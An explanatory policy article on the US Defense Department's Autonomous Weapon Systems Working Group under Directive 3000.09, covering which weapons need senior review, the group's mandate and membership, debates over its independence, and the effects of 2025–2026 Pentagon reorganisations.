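# Working groups that oversee autonomous weapons in defence ministries: mandate, membership and role in verification

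## What is an autonomous weapons working group, and why would a defence ministry need one?

An autonomous weapons working group is a standing staff body in a defence ministry. It helps senior officials examine weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own, before full development begins and again before troops receive them. The best-documented example is the US Department of Defense's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) created on 25 January 2023. Bodies with this exact name and task are chiefly American. Other states put similar questions to legal review bodies or to offices with a wider brief for military AI.

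The working group gathers the papers and advice that top Pentagon officials need to approve or reject a weapon, but does not make the decision itself. It exists because an autonomous weapon's behaviour is hard to specify in writing, and because the people who know the relevant facts about any one weapon work in many different offices.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by who picks the target. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can select targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to do this for decades. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from the Center for Strategic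 and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks it. The drone's software picks which radar to attack within the area chosen by the person who launches it.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also select and engage targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Air defence is the familiar case. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the 2023 text, Paul Scharre (2023) points to the US Navy's shipboard Aegis and the Army's Patriot, both of which have modes with varying levels of autonomy. When many missiles arrive at once, a crew may not have time to approve every shot, so it watches while the system fires. The directive's glossary defines these supervised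 weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, although many summaries treat them separately as "human on the loop" systems.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of "fire and forget" guided missiles, which steer themselves to the aircraft or vehicle a pilot has picked. Software in such a weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

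The definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. They do not mention machine learning, and CSIS cites Harpy to show that traditional software can deliver a high degree of autonomy. Using AI only to improve a hypersonic missile's flight path would not make the missile an autonomous weapon.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends a good deal on what the military permits it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator in a supervising role. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each attack. That procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, although it could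 operate autonomously under a different one.

Some cases are unclear even with these definitions. Under the 2023 glossary, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The glossary does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, and the answer could decide whether the weapon needs approval from top Pentagon officials.

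Officials have also misread the policy on a more basic point. In February 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some stage. No such rule exists, as CSIS pointed out. The belief has persisted. In June 2026 a department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, cited the directive when saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires a design that lets the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service reads this as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of every shot.

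### An order to the ministry's own staff

A defence directive is an internal order. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) contains the current rules for such orders (the Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025). A directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's components, which are its military departments, commands and agencies. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a directive on a subject that needs their direct oversight. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the second in 2023.

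Directive 3000.09 is binding within the US Department of Defense, so a general who wants a new autonomous weapon must follow it. It has no direct force outside the department, because the Pentagon has to use the Code of Federal Regulations to direct the public or another government agency. An arms manufacturer therefore meets the directive's conditions only because its customer must satisfy them.

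The directive is not a statute either. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists writing its requirements into law as an option for Congress, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would take such a step. Until Congress acts, the ministry can rewrite its own order. Its procedures encourage it to do so, because the Department of War expects offices to check their directives every year and to reissue or cancel them within about ten years. The Department of Defense's announcement of the 2023 text, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives these deadlines as one reason for the update.

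A president can also order a quick revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, calling the directive "the core Pentagon policy document" in this field and asking how a hurried revision would guard against friendly fire and civilian harm. This concern arises because officials can change a directive faster than Congress can amend a law. That speed helps them adapt to new technology, but it also lets them remove safeguards quickly.

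### Law, testing and approval

A new autonomous weapon may have to pass three separate checks, which people easily confuse.

In a legal weapons review, lawyers examine whether a weapon would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to conduct such reviews. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 makes the component that acquires or modifies the weapon responsible for arranging the review. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, above all the law of war.

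Engineers handle the technical testing. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Test and evaluation follows, with trials during development and later in realistic operating conditions against an opponent who fights back.

Policy approval is a decision by senior officials that the department should develop or field the weapon. The Pentagon's version is the senior review, which takes place before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Legal review and testing apply to both autonomous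 and semi-autonomous weapons, but only certain autonomous weapons need the senior review. According to an official article on the site of DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, all weapons face testing, reviews and management oversight, and the directive "requires something more".

The senior review relies on the other two checks but does not repeat them. Before formal development, the officials confirm that lawyers have finished a preliminary review and that test plans exist. Before fielding, they check for a completed legal review and test results. They could still reject a radar-hunting drone that lawyers find lawful and that reliably hits its targets on the test range, if they doubt that it would stay within the area and time its commander intended.

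### Why autonomy strains these checks

A reviewer can learn most of what matters about a rifle or an unguided shell from its design and normal use. An autonomous weapon's behaviour, however, depends on its software and its surroundings at the time. A system that recognises tanks by their shape may be easy to justify using in an empty desert but hard to justify in a town full of lorries and farm machinery. Scharre notes that use can affect an autonomous weapon's safety and even its lawfulness, so reviewers should consider the weapon in the context of an intended use. A lawyer's opinion therefore holds only for the uses the lawyer considered.

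Test engineers have a related difficulty, because trials can cover only some of the conditions a system will meet, and an enemy will add jamming, decoys and false signals. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already called for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour nobody designed that arises when the system meets complicated surroundings.

The software also changes, because developers retrain machine learning systems on new data, and they have to do so quickly when conditions in the field shift. In 2022 CSIS asked whether a weapon would need another senior review after every retraining, and warned that this could become an insurmountable hurdle. It proposed that officials approve the procedure for making and testing updates, and name in advance the new features that would trigger another review. The 2023 text partly adopted this approach.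 A modified weapon needs fresh approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved before. The text also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly. Each change makes the weapon a little more different from the one that officials examined, and somebody has to judge when the difference has become substantial, which neither a lawyer nor an engineer can easily do alone.

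The officials who must approve an autonomous weapon rely on second-hand evidence from across the department. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, oversees standards for operational trials. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) issues guidance on how to test AI, the General Counsel coordinates the significant legal questions, and another under secretary sets training policy. The component that wants the weapon designs it, tests it and trains the people who will use it, even though it has an interest in a favourable result.

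### How the senior review acquired a staff

The Pentagon had a senior review for ten years before it had a standing working group. It issued the first Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive required approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding, but it set up no standing body to prepare their decisions. The working group that Scharre led in 2012 drafted the directive and had no continuing part in reviews.

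The gap left it unclear, according to Scharre, how a component should start a review, or even where it should ask whether a weapon needed one. The acquisition process did not require programmes to raise the question. In 2018 the department also split one of the approving offices in two, so the directive called for a signature from an office that no longer existed.

A Pentagon spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. CSIS took the fact that nobody had attempted it as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the process was. Another possible explanation, based on Scharre's account, is that some programme managers did not know where the process began.

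The 2023 reissue kept the review essentially the same and added the staff work it had lacked. Components now send their requests to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, and they can ask the working group beforehand whether a weapon needs approval. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense that the group's job was "to essentially put the paper package together", while senior reviewers would still make the decision. The working group therefore addresses an organisational problem. Its members are well placed to notice when a weapon has too little test evidence, but the group cannot supply what is missing.

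### Verification inside a ministry and between states

"Verification" has two meanings in this field. Inside a ministry, it means checking whether the ministry's own weapons meet its conditions. Engineers use the word for checks against a specification, and Directive 3000.09 also uses it for senior officials' confirmation that a weapon meets the requirements for approval. In arms control, verification means finding out whether another state is keeping its commitments, as when inspectors visit missile bases under a nuclear treaty.

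The two tasks call for different evidence. A ministry can, in principle, open the software, read the test data and question the designers, while a foreign inspector would see only the drone. As the Altius shows, the difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one may lie in operating procedure, which an inspector can't determine from the airframe. An inspector would also have little to enforce, because talks under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have gone on since 2014 without producing a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that states in those forums have no agreed definition of them.

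The Pentagon's working group deals only with domestic verification, not with foreign arsenals. It advises only American officials, so another government could not rely on its work as proof of American restraint.

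## What is the Pentagon's working group asked to do, and who sits on it?

Under Section 5 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the working group's job is to support the senior officials who approve or reject a weapon, and to advise components of the department that want to develop or field one. The directive does not give the group a vote or the power to approve or veto a weapon.

At both stages of the senior review, the group helps these officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". The phrase could cover military need, legal exposure, relations with allies and the danger of hitting the wrong target. It covers the safety of civilians near a battlefield only as far as the department counts that safety among its own interests.

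The group advises the military departments, US Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities only when their representatives ask. Representatives can ask whether a weapon needs senior review, what problems might come up in that review, and how to address them. For example, an Army office might plan to buy a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without a further order. Members of the group might answer that the drone needs senior review, and warn that the planned trials include no jamming or that operators have no clear way to call the drone off. The office could then fix these problems before requesting the review.

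The working group's advice is not binding. Components are responsible for submitting weapons, and Section 5 does not let the group demand to review a weapon that a component has withheld. Purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of any finding that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the directive does not require anyone to send this record to the working group.

Three officials must sign at each stage of approval, so any one of them can stop a weapon by refusing. A working group member who objects has to persuade one of them to refuse.

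### A body that prepares the file

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when it rewrote the directive, saw the group as a body that assembles papers for the senior reviewers. He told reporters this was "good governance", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*.

Some early coverage described the group as having a larger role. Breaking Defense called it a "senior-level oversight group" and reported that it would conduct the senior review, but the same article quoted Horowitz saying the approval requirements had not changed. Section 5 supports Horowitz's account.

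An article in Breaking Defense described the group as a "central clearinghouse" that would make approval easier. Although the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, expected the group to be useful because the questions are technical and depend heavily on context, but he said a lot would depend on who sat on it and how the department used it.

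Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agreed that the directive helps the United States develop autonomous weapons, and objected to it for that reason. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," she said. Nothing in Section 5 contradicts her. Still, with a procedure to follow, programme managers may also submit weapons that would otherwise have gone unreviewed because nobody knew how to start a review.

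### Ten offices around the table

Section 5 of the directive gives ten offices a seat on the working group. Other parts of the directive assign duties to most of these offices, but Section 5 does not describe what each representative should contribute.

| Seat | What the office can contribute |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Receives requests for review, issues guidance on applying the directive and approves the department's position on exports. The under secretary signs at both stages. |
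| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Knows the purchasing rules, including the requirement to record why a weapon is exempt. The under secretary signs before fielding. |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Evaluates developmental testing and oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The under secretary signs before formal development. |
| General Counsel | Gives guidance on significant legal issues and coordinates on the legality of weapons submitted for review. |
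| CDAO | Evaluates the AI and cybersecurity in weapons and helps turn the department's AI ethics principles into requirements that engineers can test. |
| DOT&E | Judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards for realistic trials. |
| Joint Staff J5 | Strategy, plans and policy |
| Joint Staff J6 | Command, control, communications and cyber |
| Joint Staff J8 | Force structure, resources and assessment |
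| Legal Counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Legal advice to the Chairman |

The Joint Staff works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The directive makes the Chairman responsible for assessing military requirements and developing joint doctrine, but does not divide this work among the four offices. Their titles suggest that J5 would consider how a weapon fits war plans, J6 whether its communications will be reliable, and J8 whether the forces need it and can afford it.

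Three offices in the group share the technical work. The research under secretary oversees testable requirements for every part of a weapon except its AI. For the AI, that office works with the CDAO on requirements based on the ethics principles. DOT&E is concerned with how the whole weapon performs against an enemy who adapts. If a drone mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the fault might lie in the camera, in the software that interprets the image, or in a trial that included too few lorries. Representatives of all three offices would have to compare findings to identify the cause.

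The Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness sets training policy for these weapons but, surprisingly, has no seat on the group. The senior officials must check that operators have adequate training before a weapon is fielded, so the working group has to get that evidence from the component or from an office outside its membership.

### Who has no seat

Every member must be a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee, or an active-duty member of the armed forces. The wording of this rule closely follows an exemption in the Federal Advisory Committee Act for committees made up entirely of such employees. The act sets rules on public charters, open meetings and balanced membership for federal advisory panels, so the exemption allows the group to meet in private. The members' home offices pay their expenses.

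The rule excludes contractors and university scientists, even experts in machine learning, unless they take a government post. Section 5 does not address whether the group may invite outsiders to brief it.

The services and Special Operations Command buy the weapons and submit them for review, but they have no seats on the working group that prepares the file on those weapons. The separation is incomplete, because the Joint Staff draws its officers from the services and the group may advise a programme on how to prepare for review, then later help officials judge the result.

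Section 5 reserves no place for specialists in civilian harm either. The policy under secretary's website still lists civilian harm mitigation and response in its menu, so the policy office might be able to send someone with that expertise, but the directive does not require it to. The group's lawyers can advise on whether a weapon is lawful, but a specialist in civilian harm would be better placed to advise on how people behave around a battlefield. For example, families may flee in the same kinds of vehicle that a drone is targeting.

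Congress has no representative, and the section does not require the group to report to it.

### The argument over independence

Keeping such a group inside the ministry has good practical reasons behind it. Advisers who cannot see the test results, or the list of signals that trigger an attack, can offer little more than general principles. Much of this information is secret, but federal employees with the right clearances can read it, and they know which colleague to ask when a test report leaves something out. They can also meet quickly, because the department does not have to clear outsiders or publish notice of a meeting.

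Secrecy is a weaker reason to exclude outsiders completely. The Pentagon has long taken advice from people outside government with security clearances, for example on its Defense Policy Board. It could do the same for the working group, though this would take some extra time.

There is also a case for having the policy office lead the group. The office does not buy weapons, and the Congressional Research Service credits it with a key role in preserving civilian control of the military. Its under secretary signs off at both stages, so the group's work reaches at least one person who can refuse approval.

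The same arrangement leaves the group without independence. The under secretary for policy supervises the group, assigns its chair, approves its charter and then helps decide whether to approve the weapons it has examined. Seven of the ten seats belong to offices that work for one of the approving officials or for the Chairman, whose deputy, the Vice Chairman, is one of those officials. In 2023 only the General Counsel, the CDAO and DOT&E were outside those chains of command. An official who thinks a weapon is unsafe may therefore have to tell a superior who wants it. Section 5 does not provide for publishing a dissent or for taking a warning to the defence secretary if the approving officials disregard it.

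Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the reissued directive had not radically altered the 2012 policy and had kept many of its weaknesses. Independent members of the working group would have made it harder for the department to ignore bad test results in private, but they would not have fixed those weaknesses, because the group has to work with the directive's conditions and exemptions.

### An unpublished charter and a doubtful address

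The charter might address some of these concerns by setting out how often the group meets, whether it keeps minutes, and whether senior officials receive a minority view along with the majority's. The directive requires the under secretary for policy to approve a charter but doesn't require its publication, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

It is also unclear whether the office that handles requests still exists. Under the 2023 text, components send requests to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held. The under secretary's staff has since changed, and Inside Defense's *DOD chart mapping policy shop reorganization* (2025) describes a memo of 8 October 2025 that outlined a major reshuffle. Bertuca and Maher's *Pentagon's new senior policy leadership shake-up rattles Congress* (2025) reports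 that senior senators of both parties complained that nobody had told Congress about major shifts in officials' responsibilities.

An older staff list, the Department of Defense's *Meet the Team*, includes a deputy assistant secretary for "Force Development and Emerging Capabilities". The newer menu on the policy website has "Strategy and Force Development" instead. Horowitz's old office appears in neither the list nor the menu, so the change does not prove that the Pentagon closed it. The office may also have moved or carried on under another title.

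The 2023 directive requires requests to go to the under secretary for policy, whatever has happened to the office. A programme manager may still find that the contact named in the directive is out of date, as happened with one of the signing offices in the 2012 version.

The policy under secretary has also lost staff in a related field. In February 2026 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026) announced that it and the Defense Technology Security Administration, both listed in the older policy menu, had moved to the acquisition under secretary. The 2023 directive makes the policy under secretary responsible for approving the department's position on exports of autonomous weapons, a task that now requires relying more on experts who work for the acquisition under secretary.

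### How the reorganisations shift the balance

Section 5 lists the same offices as it did in January 2023, but some of them now report to different officials. The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took control of the office, according to Breaking Defense. Michael is also one of the three officials who must sign off on a weapon before formal development. A CDAO representative who doubts that a weapon's AI is ready therefore works for someone who will help decide whether to approve it. Michael might hear about the problem sooner, but the representative may find it awkward to press the objection once Michael favours the weapon. Of the ten seats, only the General Counsel's and DOT&E's remain outside the approving officials' chains of command.

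Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would sideline the Pentagon's work on AI. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, argues that it has made AI more prominent and freed the office to work faster. But Mapes was talking about delivering AI to the forces, not about questioning whether a weapon is safe. The January 2026 AI strategy put the CDAO in charge of seven high-priority projects, including Swarm Forge, which concerns teamwork between people and machines. Having to deliver these projects quickly gives the CDAO less reason to slow down other offices' projects.

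Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a larger change on 29 June 2026, when he created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts this official in charge of developing, buying and fielding most drones, along with their AI and swarming software. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and, as milestone decision authority, decides whether a programme moves to its next stage. The manager also sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows.

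The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the working group, and it does not cancel the senior review. An autonomous drone in the portfolio could need the manager's approval as well as the three signatures. But the manager's main task is to get drones to the forces, and the memo tells every component that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager therefore has to deliver a weapon quickly and also decide whether its tests went well enough. DOT&E might offset this pressure, but Hegseth had cut its staff sharply the year before, as Scanlon noted in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

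The memo also sets up an executive board to direct and advise the manager. The deputy secretary chairs it, and its other named members are the Vice Chairman, the acquisition and research under secretaries, and the secretaries of the military departments. Three of the four officials who sign in senior reviews will therefore have helped steer the drone programmes they later review. The Department of War did not name the fourth, the policy under secretary, to the board, nor did it name the General Counsel or DOT&E, although the deputy secretary can add members.

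The under secretary for policy still leads on policy, but must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the portfolio manager. The manager therefore has a say in the rules for the weapons in the manager's own portfolio.

The new office might also make the working group's job easier. If one official sets common safety and technical standards, the group could receive more consistent evidence than from many separate programmes. The General Counsel supervises the manager's lawyers, which preserves some legal oversight from outside the portfolio. Scanlon points out that the manager's reach is also limited because existing major programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's MQ-25 drone, stay with the services. Even so, these changes have benefited the people responsible for delivering drones more than those responsible for scrutinising that work.

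On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress has to authorise a new command of this type. The planners intend to discuss "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of 2026. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

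Under the 2023 directive, most commands that run military operations may use autonomous weapons only in ways that officials have approved. They have no seat on the working group and no stated right to ask it for advice. The directive treats Special Operations Command like a service, so it can develop weapons, must submit them for review and may consult the group. A new command with service-like powers would probably need the same treatment. The 2023 text does not mention such a new command, so the Pentagon would have to amend the directive or issue another order to settle who submits that command's weapons for review.

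## Which weapons come before the working group?

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 singles out certain weapons for senior review, and the working group helps officials examine only those. The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A number of news reports have wrongly said that it bans some or all autonomous weapons, an error that Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the Congressional Research Service both correct.

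A component has to check a new weapon against two lists. The directive does not apply to anything on the first. The four classes of weapon on the second must follow the directive's rules on testing, law and human judgment but do not need the senior review. Any other weapon that can select and engage targets by itself needs the senior officials' approval, unless an earlier approval already covers it.

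### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (for example, with a laser or a wire), mines, unexploded ordnance, and any system that is not a weapon.

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an unguided shell cannot select a target and an operator steers a wire-guided missile all the way. The exclusion of mines is less obvious, because a mine goes off without anyone choosing the victim at that moment. The directive gives no reason for leaving them out.

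Cyber weapons are also a substantial omission. The working group never reviews malware that picks which computers to attack, however little a person supervises it. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that several other policies already govern cyber systems, and that the department saw no need for this one to cover them too.

A reconnaissance drone that finds and follows vehicles by itself stays outside the directive until somebody arms it. Critics had complained that early American armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service as surveillance aircraft. Human Rights Watch thought the 2023 rules on modified weapons might address that complaint. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

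The directive applies to non-lethal weapons and to "non-kinetic" ones, which work by means other than physical impact or explosion. A jammer that selects which enemy drone to disable could come under the directive, although it might not need the senior review.

### Four classes that skip the senior review

Three of the four exemptions allow attacks only on materiel, which means equipment as opposed to people.

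| Exempt class | What it may attack | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | The weapon has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously |
| Operator-supervised weapons that protect people | Materiel | Local defence of a staffed installation, or defence of a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers |
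| Operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Materiel | The vehicles or vessels are on operational deployment |
| Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Materiel | The weapon complies with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons |

Any autonomous weapon meant to attack people therefore needs senior review, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement. Human Rights Watch accepts that the exemption for defence against incoming attacks may be legitimate. But it wants governments to prohibit weapons that target people, and objects that officials can still approve them.

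Horowitz explains that the department exempted weapons that defend ships and bases because they have existed for decades and existing procedures are enough to ensure their safety. But the wording of the exemptions has odd results. The exemption for crewed ships covers only sudden or overwhelming attacks, while the one for uncrewed vessels has no such limit. An exempt installation must also have personnel, so a gun guarding an empty fuel depot would need senior review even though the same gun guarding an empty boat at sea would not.

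Summaries of the policy sometimes confuse these classes. The Congressional Research Service says senior review applies to covered semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, but the directive exempts weapons that have only semi-autonomous modes. Human Rights Watch calls the exempt missile defences semi-autonomous, but they are autonomous under the directive's definitions and are exempt from review because of what they defend and what they shoot at.

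### The flow chart

In 2022 CSIS urged the Pentagon to publish a diagram showing which weapons need the review. The 2023 directive included one, and Breaking Defense (2023) counted it among the changes that made the review workable.

The chart begins with a proposal to develop or field a weapon. An office first checks whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether it will operate only semi-autonomously. If either is true, the project can proceed under the normal purchasing rules. Otherwise, the office checks the two exemptions for supervised defence, then the one for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. If no exemption applies, the weapon goes to the senior officials, whom the working group supports. If they refuse, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field the weapon.

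Engineers can do research, build prototypes and run experiments without senior approval until formal development starts. Horowitz lists the belief that they need approval for this early work among the myths about the directive. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing system. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review that closes the technology maturation phase. An office cannot avoid the later review by continuing to call a weapon a prototype, because putting it into operational use counts as fielding, whatever the purchasing route.

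### One gun and one munition

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, shows how the exemptions work. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches on an automatic mode, in which the gun selects targets and fires by itself. The Navy has used it in the Red Sea against missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group.

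The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, but it is exempt from senior review because its crew can stop it, it fires at equipment, and it defends a crewed ship against an attack that leaves little time to react. Horowitz attributes the exemption to the gun being "purely defensive". That explanation is slightly too broad, because a defensive gun that failed any of these conditions could still need review.

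A loitering munition is a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. If an operator sees a vehicle on the video feed and orders the munition to hit it, the munition can follow the vehicle and steer itself, even after losing its radio link, and still count as semi-autonomous, because a person picked the vehicle. A munition that works only in this way is exempt. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked much like this, with operators doing most of the flying and giving up control only for the final dive.

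If the operator instead sends the same munition to search a valley for any tank of one model, the operator has chosen only a type of target, and the munition selects the tank. A model of tank is not a "specific target group" under the directive's glossary, so the munition is no longer semi-autonomous. Because it also uses lethal force and isn't defending anything, it needs senior review.

If the component wants to use the munition both ways, it needs review, because the directive covers weapons with a mixture of autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. However, the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, while the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the component intends them to work. A component could leave the search function in the software, forbid its use, and argue that the munition is still exempt, much as operating procedure keeps Anduril's Altius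 drone semi-autonomous.

### What happens when the targets change

If the Navy wanted the Phalanx to fire automatically at people on a quayside who are attacking the ship, the gun would lose its exemption, because people are not materiel. The new version would need the full review. The Navy could not argue that it is close enough to an approved weapon, because senior officials never approved the original gun.

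The directive also forbids commanders to use the unmodified gun's automatic mode against people without specific approval, because that use falls outside the gun's exemption. A sailor who aims the gun at the attackers by hand does not trigger the review, because a person has selected the targets.

A weapon restricted to materiel targets can still kill people. Horowitz includes aircraft among the threats that the Phalanx can engage, so on his reading the exemption covers a gun that could kill a pilot when it fires at a crewed plane.

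Suppose a software update enables the loitering munition to recognise rocket launchers as well as tanks. If the munition only marks the launchers on a screen and an operator still picks each one, it remains semi-autonomous. Engineers must test the change, but the senior officials do not have to approve it. If the update lets a previously semi-autonomous munition select and attack launchers on its own, the munition becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the full review.

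The result is less certain if officials have already approved the munition to hunt tanks. Adding rocket launchers changes its intended targets, so the need for another review depends on whether these now "substantially differ" from the approved ones. The case for another review is strong because rocket launchers look more like civilian lorries than tanks do. An update that helps the munition recognise the same tank in snow would fit more easily within the old approval, if officials had approved the munition for winter use. The directive does not define "substantially", so much depends on how precisely officials worded their first approval.

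Senior officials must review a weapon again if it is modified. This rule does not require a new review if the enemy starts using inflatable decoys but the munition stays the same, so the people monitoring the weapon in service have to notice the problem.

### No rule requires a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the omission was deliberate. A weapon can operate autonomously once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy it (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

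Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then turns on its sensor, uses image-recognition software to find an enemy aircraft, and attacks. Nobody can call it back after launch. Horowitz sees human judgment in the decisions to use force and to launch. He is less optimistic about an autonomous tank, which would meet a far greater variety of targets and circumstances, and he expects people to oversee it much more closely.

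Part of the confusion comes from the word "loop", which can mean the decision to fire a particular weapon or the wider process in which commanders approve a mission and send forces into battle. American nuclear policy does use the phrase "human in the loop". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised one for all actions critical to a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

Senior officers have read a similar rule into the policy on conventional weapons. CSIS quotes General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, saying in 2021 that a lethal attack on a person required a human in the decision-making process, and that he believed this was within current policy. That same year, an army colonel thought the directive prohibited a type of counter-drone autonomy, but CSIS found that the directive expressly exempted it from senior review. Errors like his can stop an office from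 developing a weapon that needs no extra approval.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left this standard vague because the right level varies with the situation. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear who decides what is appropriate.

### How much the components decide for themselves

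The component that owns a weapon is the first to decide its category. The directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit every autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", but it does not name an independent official to decide which weapons those are. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association raised this point, and Human Rights Watch later asked for more clarity on it. A Pentagon official had told campaigners in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, which suggests that components do not always decide alone. Still, the working group advises them only when they ask.

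The main documentary safeguard is the written record that purchasing rules are supposed to require for an exempt weapon. The component should make this record before formal development and again before fielding, whichever purchasing route it uses. The requirement covers only the four exemptions. The directive does not require a similar record when a component decides that something is not a weapon system, or that an earlier approval covers a modified weapon. This is strange, because these can be the hardest judgments to make.

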